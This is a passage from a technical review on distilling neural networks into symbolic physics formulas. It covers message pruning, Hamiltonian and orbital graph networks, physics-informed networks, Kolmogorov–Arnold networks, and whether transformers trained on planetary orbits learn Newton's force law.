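Tan and colleagues switched the noise off after training and used the means as messages, but their KL network still had an error of 7.29 on springs, compared with 0.24 for the unconstrained network. Noise during testing therefore can't fully explain the error. The network had probably learned only a coarse version of the force, because finer detail would have increased the KL penalty more than it reduced the prediction error. A smaller weight on the penalty should help, but both studies used a weight of 1.

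### Hidden variables outside graph networks

The KL penalty comes from variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a few noisy numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) had already adapted this design to physics. Its network, SciNet, compresses observations into a small set of hidden numbers. A second part of the network receives those numbers and a question, and predicts the answer instead of reconstructing the input. The loss includes the KL divergence multiplied by an adjustable factor β, so a user can trade accuracy against compression. The designer still chooses how many hidden numbers to start with, and the paper suggests adding more if training fails to find a good representation.

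In a graph network, the sum over neighbours makes the messages linear. SciNet has no such sum, so it could store the cube of a physical parameter as easily as the parameter itself. A KL penalty can therefore indicate how many parameters a system has without determining the form in which the network stores them. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), which uses the same kind of penalty, notes that a hidden variable may also be a linear combination of the standard physical concepts, and tests extra constraints to separate them.

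Disentangled sparsity, which Cranmer and other colleagues introduced in 2021, limits the inputs to each hidden variable. The review *Explainable AI* (2026) describes the method as deriving a formula for each hidden variable from a small subset of many inputs. This makes the symbolic search easier, but it addresses a different problem from the penalties on messages. A network whose hidden variables each depend on only two inputs could still have more hidden variables than the problem requires.

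### Pruning to a chosen width

Pruning removes the surplus components directly instead of relying on a penalty to empty them. Tan and colleagues pass 10,240 random examples from the validation data through the edge function, rank the message components by how much they vary, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. They repeat this during training, keeping fewer components each time, and stop pruning 65% of the way through.

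The source code of SymTorch gives the schedule. If the message starts with N₀ components and should end with N, the number removed by step t is

(N₀ − N) × ½(1 − cos(πt/T)), rounded up,

where T is the step at which pruning ends. Going from 100 components to two in a run of 100 epochs, or passes through the data, would leave 94 components after epoch 10, 78 after epoch 20, 33 after epoch 40, 14 after epoch 50 and two from epoch 65. The slow start gives the network time to learn something before it loses many components. For the last 35 epochs, it trains as an ordinary network with two-component messages, so the argument for narrow messages applies to the result just as it does to a network that was narrow from the beginning.

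Pruning selects which message components survive, but the researcher supplies how many. In the software, the user has to enter the final width, which has no default value, and the schedule continues to that number whatever happens to the prediction error. According to the tutorial for the particle experiment, SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, the pruned network has only two message components, the same as the bottleneck. Tan and colleagues write that pruning discovers the optimal dimension automatically, and they present it as an advantage over a fixed bottleneck because it doesn't require knowing the dimension beforehand. They describe the width as falling until it matches that of the system, but they give no rule for recognizing when that has happened.

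A small example in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* illustrates the difference. The target is 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄ plus some noise. One network turns five inputs into 32 components, and a linear layer combines these into the prediction. The user asks for two components, and pruning delivers two:

−9.18x₀² + (x₀ + 3.79) sin x₄

9.05x₀² + 0.23x₀x₄ − 4.99 sin x₄

The linear layer multiplies the first component by −0.104 and the second by 0.178. The total is about 2.57x₀² − 1.28 sin x₄, with small leftover terms, so the prediction is nearly right. But the output is a single number, so one component would have been enough. With two, the network can add any function to one component and cancel it in the other, so neither formula has to mean anything by itself. This problem doesn't show up in the training loss, which was 0.0025 with 18 components, 0.0020 with four and 0.0018 at the end with two.

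Ranking components by how much they vary could also lead pruning to remove a useful component and keep a less useful one. A component that varies little may still be important if the node function multiplies it by a large weight, and in the pruning version only the very weak weight decay discourages that. Gradual removal reduces the damage, because the network can move the lost signal to other components before the next cut. SymTorch also re-ranks all the components at each pruning step, using their values before the mask, so a component that it has switched off can return if changes in the shared hidden layers make it vary more. The user has to stop calling the pruning function to make the removal permanent.

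With a small change, pruning could find the width. The researcher would let pruning continue down to a single component, record the prediction error at each width after some retraining, and go back to the last width before the error jumped. For a two-dimensional force, the error should jump when the message shrinks from two components to one. This applies the 2019 suggestion of narrowing the message until predictions get worse, but within one training run. The researcher would still have to judge how large an increase counts as a jump.

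Other recent methods prune the formula itself rather than the hidden variables. *Sparse Interpretable Deep Learning with LIES Networks for Symbolic Regression* (Montazerin, Al Aawar and colleagues, 2025) builds a network from logarithms, exponentials, sines and identity functions, and trains it with a loss that favours few connections. *SymbolNet* (2024) prunes weights, inputs and mathematical operators during a single training run, with a separate penalty for each. *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025), which applies SymbolNet to particle physics, describes trainable thresholds that control which operators and connections remain. SymbolNet adjusts the strength of its penalties automatically, so the user doesn't have to tune them, but it still needs a target level of sparsity.

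## Separable parts and physical structure built into the network

Narrow messages and penalties limit how much information passes between the parts of a network. A designer can also limit each part to one function and give it only the inputs that function needs. If no other part can compute that function, the part must contain all of it, and a formula fitted to that part should have the right form.

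In practice it is hard to rule out every overlap between parts. Two parts can often divide a function between them in many ways that all give the same predictions, and then the data can't determine what each part contains.

### Energy as a sum of self and pair terms

Hamiltonian mechanics describes a system through its total energy H, a function of the positions x and momenta p of its bodies. The motion follows from the derivatives:

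dx/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂x

For a single free body, H is the kinetic energy p²/2m, and its derivative p/m is the velocity.

Earlier Hamiltonian graph networks calculated H from a sum of many-component vectors, so no part of the network corresponded to the energy of one pair. Cranmer and colleagues simplified the design in 2020 and called the result a flattened Hamiltonian graph network. It consists of two small networks, one for single bodies and one for pairs:

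H = Σᵢ H_self(vᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ H_pair(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The program adds up all the outputs and differentiates the total to predict accelerations. The network is never given energy values during training. Because energy is a single number, the pair term has one component in any number of dimensions, so the designer doesn't need to choose a width.

For charged particles, whose true potential is proportional to q₁q₂/r, the symbolic search returned

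H_pair ≈ 0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

The first term has the right form. The others contain only constants and charges, which never change, so their derivatives are zero and they don't affect the motion. Because the network could have added any function of the charges and masses, a linear fit to the true energy, like the one used for forces, can't test the pair term, so the researchers had to rely on the formula.

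The strength of the potential is harder to check. In the simulation's own units, Hamilton's equations would fix the coefficient at 1, or at 0.5 if the sum counts each pair twice. Cranmer and colleagues treat the coefficient as an arbitrary constant and don't explain its value of 0.0019, which may come from rescaling the data.

According to the paper's main text, this network needs no regularization because the message already has the right dimension. According to the appendix, however, the researchers did penalize the pair term, since it can absorb self energy. With eight bodies, each body belongs to 14 ordered pairs. If H_pair includes a fourteenth of the kinetic energy of both its bodies, the pair terms add up to the full kinetic energy, and H_self can be zero. The predictions are unchanged, but neither part has a clean formula any more. A penalty on H_pair gives this arrangement a higher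 loss than leaving the kinetic energy in H_self. Training on different numbers of bodies should also help, because with four bodies the same pair function would supply only six fourteenths of the kinetic energy.

The penalty doesn't remove every ambiguity. The sum includes both H_pair(v₁, v₂) and H_pair(v₂, v₁), so the network can add to H_pair any function that changes sign when the two bodies swap places, because the two contributions cancel. Such a function could depend on position, and it would appear in the extracted formula. A penalty on size discourages it, and so would averaging the two orderings before the symbolic search.

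The assumption of conserved energy is false for one of the simulated systems, a set of springs with friction. Without friction, the Hamiltonian network's error in two dimensions was 0.016, compared with 0.045 for the L1 network. With friction it was 0.35, compared with 0.30. The Hamiltonian network lost its advantage, but its predictions didn't collapse. It may have found a way around the assumption: a term in H that multiplies position by momentum produces a drag force when differentiated by position. The same term gives wrong velocities, but the training target was the acceleration. A modest prediction error is therefore no proof that the energy function is physically right. (The researchers report that they could extract potentials for all their systems, but the only one they print is for charges.)

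### Treating masses and particle types as unknowns

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) built more physics into the network and also left more for it to learn. They trained it on 30 years of positions and accelerations from NASA orbital data for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), but did not give it the masses.

The edge function computes one force for each pair of bodies. The program builds in Newton's third law by applying that force to one body and its negative to the other. It builds in the second law by adding the forces on each body and dividing the sum by a trainable number that stays the same throughout the data. There is no learned node function, so nothing after the sum can undo a mixing of the force components.

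These two laws make the trainable numbers behave like masses. Suppose only two bodies interact, with trainable numbers s₁ and s₂ and accelerations a₁ and a₂. Equal and opposite forces require s₁a₁ = −s₂a₂, so the ratio of s₁ to s₂ equals the inverse ratio of the accelerations, which is the ratio of the true masses. The overall scale remains free, so the researchers fixed it by setting the Sun's number to 1.

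The learned masses were off by about 9.1% on average. PySR then searched for a formula for the edge function, using 500 examples, and the highest-scoring result was Newton's law:

F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

The researchers replaced the edge function with this formula and retrained the masses, which cut the average error to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. The largest errors were mostly in the masses of bodies that barely affect the others, such as small moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on other bodies.

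Lemos and colleagues also supplied distances and forces on logarithmic scales, used spherical coordinates, and randomly rotated the data so that the network would not favor a direction. They state that the rediscovery was possible only with such prior knowledge.

Allier, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks*, assumed less about hidden properties. They gave each particle a vector of two trainable numbers without specifying what the numbers represent. In a simulation of 4,800 particles that attract and repel each other, the vectors formed three clusters, which matched the three true particle types. Classification was 99% accurate with 16 types but fell to 78% with 64, probably because the data contained too few examples of each combination.

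For gravity-like forces, PySR recovered the m/r² law and the 16 masses from these networks. For electric forces it recovered the 1/r² dependence and a strength for each kind of pair. The researchers then looked for charges whose products matched those strengths, and found the true values −1, 1 and 2 to within about 0.02. (The products would be the same if every charge changed sign, so the signs are a matter of convention.)

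The method did less well on boids, a model of flocking in which each particle responds to its neighbours' positions and velocities. The network separated the particle types almost perfectly, but the symbolic search did not find the interaction formula. When the researchers supplied the correct formula, they could estimate its constants for each type, so the network's structure had isolated the interaction and the remaining difficulty was the search.

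All of this assumes that the data include every particle. When the researchers removed 10% of the particles from the attraction and repulsion data, classification accuracy fell from 100% to 67%, and the error in the learned interaction rose tenfold. Removing particles from the gravity data also severely degraded the results, although the search still recovered the exponent in the force law very accurately.

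### A part with too many inputs

Allier and colleagues warn that a function with access to a particle's absolute position and the time can learn that particle's motion independently of its neighbours. They kept these inputs out of the interaction function, except when learning a hidden field that depends on position and time.

*Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* treats grid points as nodes and uses one shared pair function for all neighbouring points. This suits many physics equations, where the change at a point depends on nearby conditions and the rule is the same everywhere. But the node function also receives the coordinates x, y and t.

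On a vibrating surface with 0.2% noise in the data, the search returned

u = sin(3.1416x) sin(3.1416y) cos(3.1416t)

This matches the true solution to all the digits shown. However, it is a solution of the wave equation for one particular vibration, not the wave equation itself. It has no terms for neighbouring points, and it would be wrong for a surface that started in a different shape.

A fluid test had a similar result. It used a pattern of vortices that keeps its shape while every velocity shrinks by the same factor, 0.9900498 per time step. Without noise, the extracted formula did not depend on the messages. With 0.1% noise, it multiplied the old velocity by about 0.9900558 and added a small correction from the messages. That factor is nearly exact, but a flow this simple doesn't require the network to learn how one part of a fluid pushes on another.

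The pair function played a larger role in a test with a drifting, spreading pulse, where the extracted formulas were approximate. The true equation contains the two slopes of the pulse in the ratio 1 to 0.5. Two of the extracted formulas have ratios of 1 to 0.50 and 1 to 0.51, but they also contain an incorrect term proportional to the height of the pulse.

### Three forces in a dusty plasma

In a laboratory experiment, the true force law is not known in advance. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues filmed plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre wide floating in an electrically charged gas for *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023). The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.

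They assumed that each particle's horizontal acceleration is a sum of three terms, and gave each term its own network:

| Term | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Force from another particle | horizontal distance, both heights, both size labels | strength of the force along the line between the particles |
| Force from the surroundings | the particle's position and size label | a horizontal force |
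| Drag from the gas | the particle's size label | a coefficient that multiplies velocity |

The masses were unknown. Heavier particles float lower, so the researchers used each particle's average height as its size label.

On test data, the sum of the three terms explained more than 99% of the variance in all five experiments. Yu and colleagues point out that this tests only the sum, not the individual terms. They chose the inputs to overlap as little as possible, but some overlap is unavoidable. For example, if particles repel each other with a force that grows in proportion to distance, with strength k, the total force on particle i from all N particles is kN(xᵢ − X), directed outwards, where X is the average position of the group. If X hardly moves, a force from the surroundings could have the same effect.

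The researchers therefore looked for a check that did not depend on the total. The drag coefficient gives a sphere's diameter through a known law, and the diameter gives its mass. The pair forces give a second estimate of the mass. The two estimates came from separate networks and agreed closely, which is much better evidence for the split than the fit to the accelerations.

The pair network was not constrained to obey Newton's third law, and the forces it learned violated it. When two nearly identical particles were at different heights, one accelerated about twice as much as the other at the shortest distance. This is physically reasonable, because each particle leaves a wake of ions below it that acts on its neighbours. At equal heights, the forces were equal and opposite, as theory predicts.

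Yu and colleagues did not run an open search for a formula. They fitted the standard one for a screened electric force at equal heights:

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ)

where ρ is the horizontal distance and λ is the distance over which the plasma weakens the force. The fit was good but had visible systematic errors. The usual assumption is that λ depends only on the plasma, but it differed by almost a factor of three between pairs of particles. The separation had worked well enough to show that the textbook formula is only an approximation. It does not follow that a short exact formula exists.

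### Known equations in the loss

Physics-informed neural networks instead put prior knowledge of physics into the training loss. The network itself can be ordinary, for example with a position and a time as inputs and a temperature as output. Software differentiates the network's output to measure how far it departs from a known equation, and the loss includes the square of that departure. Further terms can penalize a wrong starting state or wrong values at the edges.

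Tan and colleagues tested this on three systems, each with only ten data points. For the heat equation, the loss penalized departures from

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

along with departures from a starting temperature of sin(πx) and a temperature of zero at both ends. The diffusivity α was a trainable number that started at 0. The wave equation had the same kind of setup, with an unknown wave speed c. For the damped oscillator, a spring that gradually stops vibrating, the researchers wrote the correct constants into the loss. The ten oscillator points covered only the first 36% of the time range, but the loss checked the equation at 30 times across the whole range.

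After training, the researchers sampled 5,000 outputs from each network and ran PySR on them.

| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005e^(−2t) cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) cos(−19.625t) |

The heat formula implies a diffusivity α of 0.201, against a true value of 0.2, and the wave formula implies the true speed, 0.670. These constants are meaningful because the network outputs the temperature or displacement directly, without the hidden mixing that affects messages. The equation and the conditions at the start and edges also rule out almost every other function. Once they hold, one accurate reading of the temperature inside the bar would determine α.

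That leaves little for the search to discover. The loss already contained the starting shape sin(πx), so the 3.144 only recovers the π given there. The diffusivity and the wave speed came from the data.

The oscillator formula is less accurate even though the loss contained the right constants. Its frequency is 1.4% too low and it has no phase shift. These errors partly offset each other, and cancel exactly at a time of about 0.36. But the formula gives the oscillator an initial velocity of −2, when it should start at rest, and it doesn't satisfy the equation in the loss. Anyone could have calculated the correct frequency, 19.90, directly from the constants the researchers supplied.

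A wrong equation in the loss can go unnoticed. Suppose the bar also loses heat to the air, at a rate of 0.5 times its temperature. The true solution is then sin(πx) e^(−2.474t). The simple heat equation fits this perfectly if α is 0.251 instead of 0.2. The distilled formula would match this experiment exactly, but the diffusivity calculated from it would be about 25% too high. A second experiment with a different starting shape would expose the mistake, because heat loss to the air shrinks broad and narrow temperature patterns at the same rate, while diffusion shrinks narrow ones faster.

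### One-variable functions on every connection

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, apply the idea of separate jobs to every connection. An ordinary network multiplies each signal by a learned weight and then applies a fixed function at each node. In a KAN, each connection has its own learned function of one variable, usually a flexible curve called a spline, and the nodes mostly just add. Such a network can still multiply two inputs, since

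xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

uses only sums and squares. By the theorem that gives the networks their name, sums and continuous one-variable functions are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. But the theorem allows very irregular curves that no familiar formula would match.

The usual method adds two penalties to the loss. The first is an L1 penalty on the average size of each curve's output. The second is an entropy penalty, which is needed because splitting one curve into four quarter-sized copies leaves the L1 penalty unchanged. If pⱼ is connection j's share of the total size in its layer, the entropy penalty is −Σpⱼ ln pⱼ, which is 0 for a single active connection and ln 4, or about 1.39, for four equal ones. Pruning then removes the weak nodes, and a named function such as a sine or a square replaces each remaining curve.

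Sums limit the shapes the curves can take, much as they do for messages. If the network computes g(a(x) + b(y)) and g has an inverse, any other curves that give the same output can differ only by scaling and shifting a and b, with a matching change in g. This follows from the same functional equation that makes narrow messages linear. The argument fails where a node has only one incoming connection. The network can then distort one curve arbitrarily and reverse the distortion in the next, so neither needs to resemble a named function.

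Replacing the learned curves with formulas is a further source of error. *KAN-SR* (2025) fits functions from a library to each curve, with a penalty on complicated ones, and then combines the results layer by layer. The researchers set the penalties by hand and tuned them during the experiments. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) chooses from eight functions by their R² and uses the dominant ones to identify the family of the law, such as z² + c. Its library has no reciprocal function. If the true curve were 1/r, with r between 1 and 2, a straight line would explain 97% of its variance, so the procedure could return the wrong function with a high R².

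Recent tests show that this step needs care, but they don't establish how often it returns the true formula:

- *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) deals with the instability of choosing a function for each connection separately. It uses ten physics formulas with known answers to test whether small changes in training or conversion settings alter the result.
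- *Symbolic-KAN* (2026) selects the named functions during training. On simple test functions, the selected ones "reflect key components of the target function", which is a weaker result than recovering it.
- *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also favors named functions during training. It compares how closely the curves match such functions on ten standard problems. The new method did better than a plain KAN in 114 of 180 comparisons and tied in the other 66.

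The score in the last of these tests is a poor guide to exact recovery, because a network can consist entirely of recognizable functions and still compute the wrong result. In one case, the trained network had no active connections left and received a score of 100% by convention.

### Do these designs assume the answer?

When researchers build this much physics into a network, the formulas they extract may only restate it. How much this happens depends on the design.

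| Design | What the researchers supplied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened Hamiltonian network | an energy made of self and pair terms | how pair energy depends on charge and distance |
| Lemos and colleagues | Newton's second and third laws, no preferred place or direction | the inverse-square law, the product of the masses, and the masses |
| Allier and colleagues | interactions within a set distance, fixed hidden properties | particle types, masses, and the formula in simple cases |
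| Yu and colleagues | pair forces, surroundings and drag as separate terms | unequal forces, masses, charges, and errors in the standard formula |
| Physics-informed networks | the equation, and starting and edge conditions for heat and waves | diffusivity and wave speed |
| KANs | a list of named functions | which functions to use and how to combine them |

The objection is strongest for the physics-informed tests, where the researchers supplied the law and the search mostly returned its solution. It is weaker for the solar system, because Newton's second and third laws hold for springs and electric charges as well as gravity, so the network could have learned a different dependence on distance. Still, the researchers knew what they were looking for when they chose the coordinates and the allowed operations. The dusty plasma results are the best evidence against the objection, because they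 contradicted what the researchers would have expected from standard theory.

The plasma example also shows how a false assumption could produce a believable wrong answer. The solar system design requires forces to be equal and opposite. If someone applied it to the two nearly identical particles, one of which accelerates twice as much as the other, it could fit those accelerations only by making one particle twice as heavy.

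Nearly all the particle designs assume that forces act between pairs. Yu and colleagues expected this to hold only approximately in their plasma. To see what a three-body force would do, suppose each neighbour has a property u, and two neighbours with values u and v together exert a force uv on a third body. A design that only adds pair forces has to approximate uv by f(u) + f(v). If u and v vary independently around an average of m, the best approximation in terms of squared error is

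f(u) = mu − m²/2

For values spread evenly between 1 and 2, this gives f(u) = 1.5u − 1.125 and explains 98% of the variance. The symbolic search would return a short formula for a pair force that doesn't exist. Its coefficient, 1.5, is just the average of u in the training data.

A less constrained graph network could do better. With the message (u, u²), as in the earlier example of a message that is too wide, the node function can calculate the sum of uv over all pairs of neighbours exactly, for any number of neighbours. Neither message component is a force, but if the researchers also distilled the node function, the complete formula would be correct.

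Researchers can test for this problem by retraining on a different range of data. If u were between 2 and 3, the constant in the false pair law would shift from 1.5 to 2.5, whereas the constants in a real pair law would not change.

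## Weak general constraints: force laws in transformers

Every design in the previous section started from some physics or a list of likely functions, but a transformer starts with neither. It predicts the next item in a sequence and can use any earlier item in its context, the stretch of the sequence available to it. No part of it has to represent a force. Tan and colleagues have replaced layers of a language-model transformer with formulas, but there is no known law to compare those formulas with. Researchers have therefore used planetary orbits, which follow a known law, to test whether a transformer can learn that law without help from its design.

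### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million planetary systems and recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

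To look for the force, they fine-tuned the transformer, training it further on a new task. They first gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. For the symbolic search, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 one-planet systems and ran PySR on its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies. In the table below, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them. The last column assumes masses in units of the Sun's mass, as in the simulation.

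| Sample | Extracted formula for the force | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² | |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | a heavier star pulls less |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | practically constant, at 0.54 |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | swings wildly with the planet's mass, ignores distance |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | rises and falls in waves with distance |
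| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | depends only on the star |

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple model that predicts a force from the two most similar training examples. PySR recovered m₁m₂/r² from its predictions in all five samples. PySR could therefore find the law, which needs only about eight of the 20 nodes they allowed.

But the control had information that the transformer lacked. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, and the simulated planets did not pull on one another, so the recorded positions contain practically no information about m₁. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and the masses do affect the positions. That run produced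 the formula m₁/e^r, which is still wrong, though it does fall with distance and rise with one of the masses.

The wide range of the forces may have been another handicap. The planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000, the stars' by ten, and the squared sizes of the orbits by about 20,000, so the forces vary by a factor of roughly two billion. Vafa and colleagues chose the final weights by squared error, which depends almost entirely on the largest forces. Lemos and colleagues avoided this problem in their graph network by putting forces on a logarithmic scale. The simple control avoids it too, because it copies values from similar examples.

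Vafa and colleagues also used a test that isn't specific to force, the inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, each on 100 examples of a different simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities. If the transformer had learned to rely on those quantities, each copy should have given similar predictions for two moments with nearly the same physical state. Instead, the copies often gave different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different ones.

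### Smooth positions and stable predictions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to three missing constraints, none specific to gravity: nearby positions should have similar representations, predictions should be robust to small errors, and the next position should depend only on the recent past.

Binning breaks the first constraint. Before training, the transformer represents every bin by a random vector, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the model has to learn their order. Liu and colleagues examined the model that Vafa's team had released and looked for the weighted sum of each vector's entries that best matched the bin's coordinate. The best R² was about 0.86. For bins spread evenly from −50 to 50 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, while each bin is only 0.014 AU wide.

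They argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances, let alone forces. But the same network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have stored them in some form that a weighted sum doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues allow for this, but they also show that a good linear map is possible. In small experiments on sine waves, the unexplained variance fell by a factor of about 2.2 each time the data doubled and about 2.5 each time the number of bins halved. With 7,000 bins, the gains from extra data eventually slowed.

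Using the raw coordinates removes the need to learn a map but can make the predictions unstable. Each predicted position becomes an input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate, and the predicted planets often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the network had to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. Raw coordinates then beat bins at every amount of data tested, provided the noise was well chosen. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

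### Context length as a bottleneck in time

These two changes improved the predictions, but getting an accurate force required a much shorter context. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on elliptical orbits around a fixed star, with positions 0.2 time units apart. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal values, fitted to match a chosen quantity. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse (its two axes, and a vector for its direction and elongation).

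| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. As context length increased between the two, the force became steadily harder to read from the network, while the ellipse became steadily easier to read.

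A standard approximation shows why two positions favour the force. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and a network can calculate them with fixed weights. Only the acceleration requires a nonlinear calculation. For a circular orbit at distance 1 in these simulations, the acceleration term is 0.04 and the approximation error is only about 0.3% of that. The error is much larger for planets that pass close to the star, so the network can't use this formula everywhere.

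A short context limits what reaches the network from the past, much as a narrow message limits what passes between two bodies, but it constrains what the network learns less strictly. If a message has as many dimensions as the force and the predictions are perfect, the message must be a linear transformation of the force. A context of two positions makes the force easier to use, but the network could still work out the ellipse and follow it. The star's pull had the same strength in every simulation, so two positions and the time between them generally determine the whole orbit.

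Because the star was fixed, this remedy would also not work unchanged on the 2025 data, where the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten. The network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to infer how strongly a star pulls. The width of the bins is another problem. Over one week, the Sun's pull shifts a planet at the Earth's distance by about 0.0145 AU from a straight-line continuation, which is roughly the width of one bin. At Jupiter's distance, the shift is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. In the weekly sequences, the network therefore often can't detect the force from a few successive positions and has to rely on a long history.

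### Better predictions without the force

The long-context networks predicted orbits more accurately than the short-context ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise, and the formula above supports this explanation. If each position has an independent error of 0.1, the straight-line part has an error of about 0.22, more than five times the acceleration term at distance 1. A network with 100 positions can average out such errors.

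Of these networks, the one with the less accurate force predicts better, so a researcher who chose between them by prediction error would pick it. With message width, the concern was only that a wide message might predict as well as a narrow one without containing the force.

An ellipse exactly describes the orbit of one planet around one star, so such orbits can't show that a network should have learned forces. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several models of the world can fit the same narrow task. He suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems where continuing a curve fails. He also advises against a hard limit on context, since some tasks need long memory, and would rather have only some of the attention heads (the units that combine information from different positions) work locally.

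Other general-purpose networks also yield regularities like Kepler's laws. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a predictive network trained on simulated orbits. Its internal frequencies vary with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. The network could have matched this law without calculating a force, because an orbit's frequency is already visible in its trajectory.

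### What a readable force proves

Liu and colleagues chose the force as a target and found a weighted sum that matched it, rather than extracting a formula from their transformers. As they acknowledge, this works only if the researcher already knows what to look for. If the law were unknown, there would be nothing to fit the probe to.

An R² of 0.999 also doesn't establish the form of the law. For circular orbits with radii spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the range of orbit sizes in these simulations, 1/r^2.2 matches 1/r² with an R² of about 0.999 after scaling and shifting. The actual orbits include close approaches, which separate the two laws more clearly, but a symbolic search would still be a much stricter test of the exponent.

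For comparison with the lower score of 0.9, a weighted sum of the raw coordinates explains only about 28% of the variance in a force component on the same circular orbits. The long-context network therefore contains much of what it would need to calculate the force, though not precisely. Part of both scores could come from the number of internal values, since a weighted sum of hundreds of nonlinear functions can approximate many smooth curves. Probing an untrained network of the same size would show how much.

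Even a perfect probe can't show that the network uses the quantity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They gave a planning system the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still recovered the state with an R² of 1, but the system predicted and controlled the cart less well. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that a network may also use a physical parameter that no linear probe can extract.

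Interventions give more direct evidence. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), researchers disturbed the layers of a video generator one at a time. The layers where probes read the physics best were not the ones where a disturbance changed the video most. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study that ran two tests of correlation and two of causation on transformers trained on oscillators. The study concluded that the transformers calculate the matrix exponential, a standard way of solving the equations for oscillators.

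Distillation may also be hard when a network spreads a quantity across many dimensions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports that researchers had to change dozens of a video model's internal dimensions together to alter the direction of motion that a probe read from it. A symbolic search on any one of those dimensions would probably not find a formula for direction.

### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

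Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the 2025 result on different grounds. They argue that the transformer did encode the force and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the orbit experiment, froze the trained transformer and fitted a linear probe to the true forces. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the transformer had contributed a good deal. (They chose which layer to probe by its score on the same 50 test sets, so 0.91 is probably somewhat too high.)

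They then ran PySR on the probe's output. The best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The inverse-square term itself contains neither mass, although the true force is proportional to both. Internò and colleagues count the first term as a recovery of the inverse-square law, while calling the whole formula an approximation. The simpler candidates give less reason for confidence:

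1/(1/r + 1.16)  and  sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48))

The force grows with distance everywhere in the first, and until r is about 22 in the second. The search found an inverse-square term only in a longer formula with an unexplained remainder, so it fell well short of exact recovery.

They attribute the damage to the fine-tuning data, which contained a single star mass, so the network could discard information about speed and distance and rely on constants. That fits the run on our own solar system, which has only one star, but not the five formulas in the table, which came from systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

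Still, their wider warning about fine-tuning is sound. In a supernova simulation, their networks predicted the next state badly, and a probe on the frozen network was off by about 140% on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%. The fine-tuned network had evidently learned the task from the new labels, so a good score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the network had learned before.

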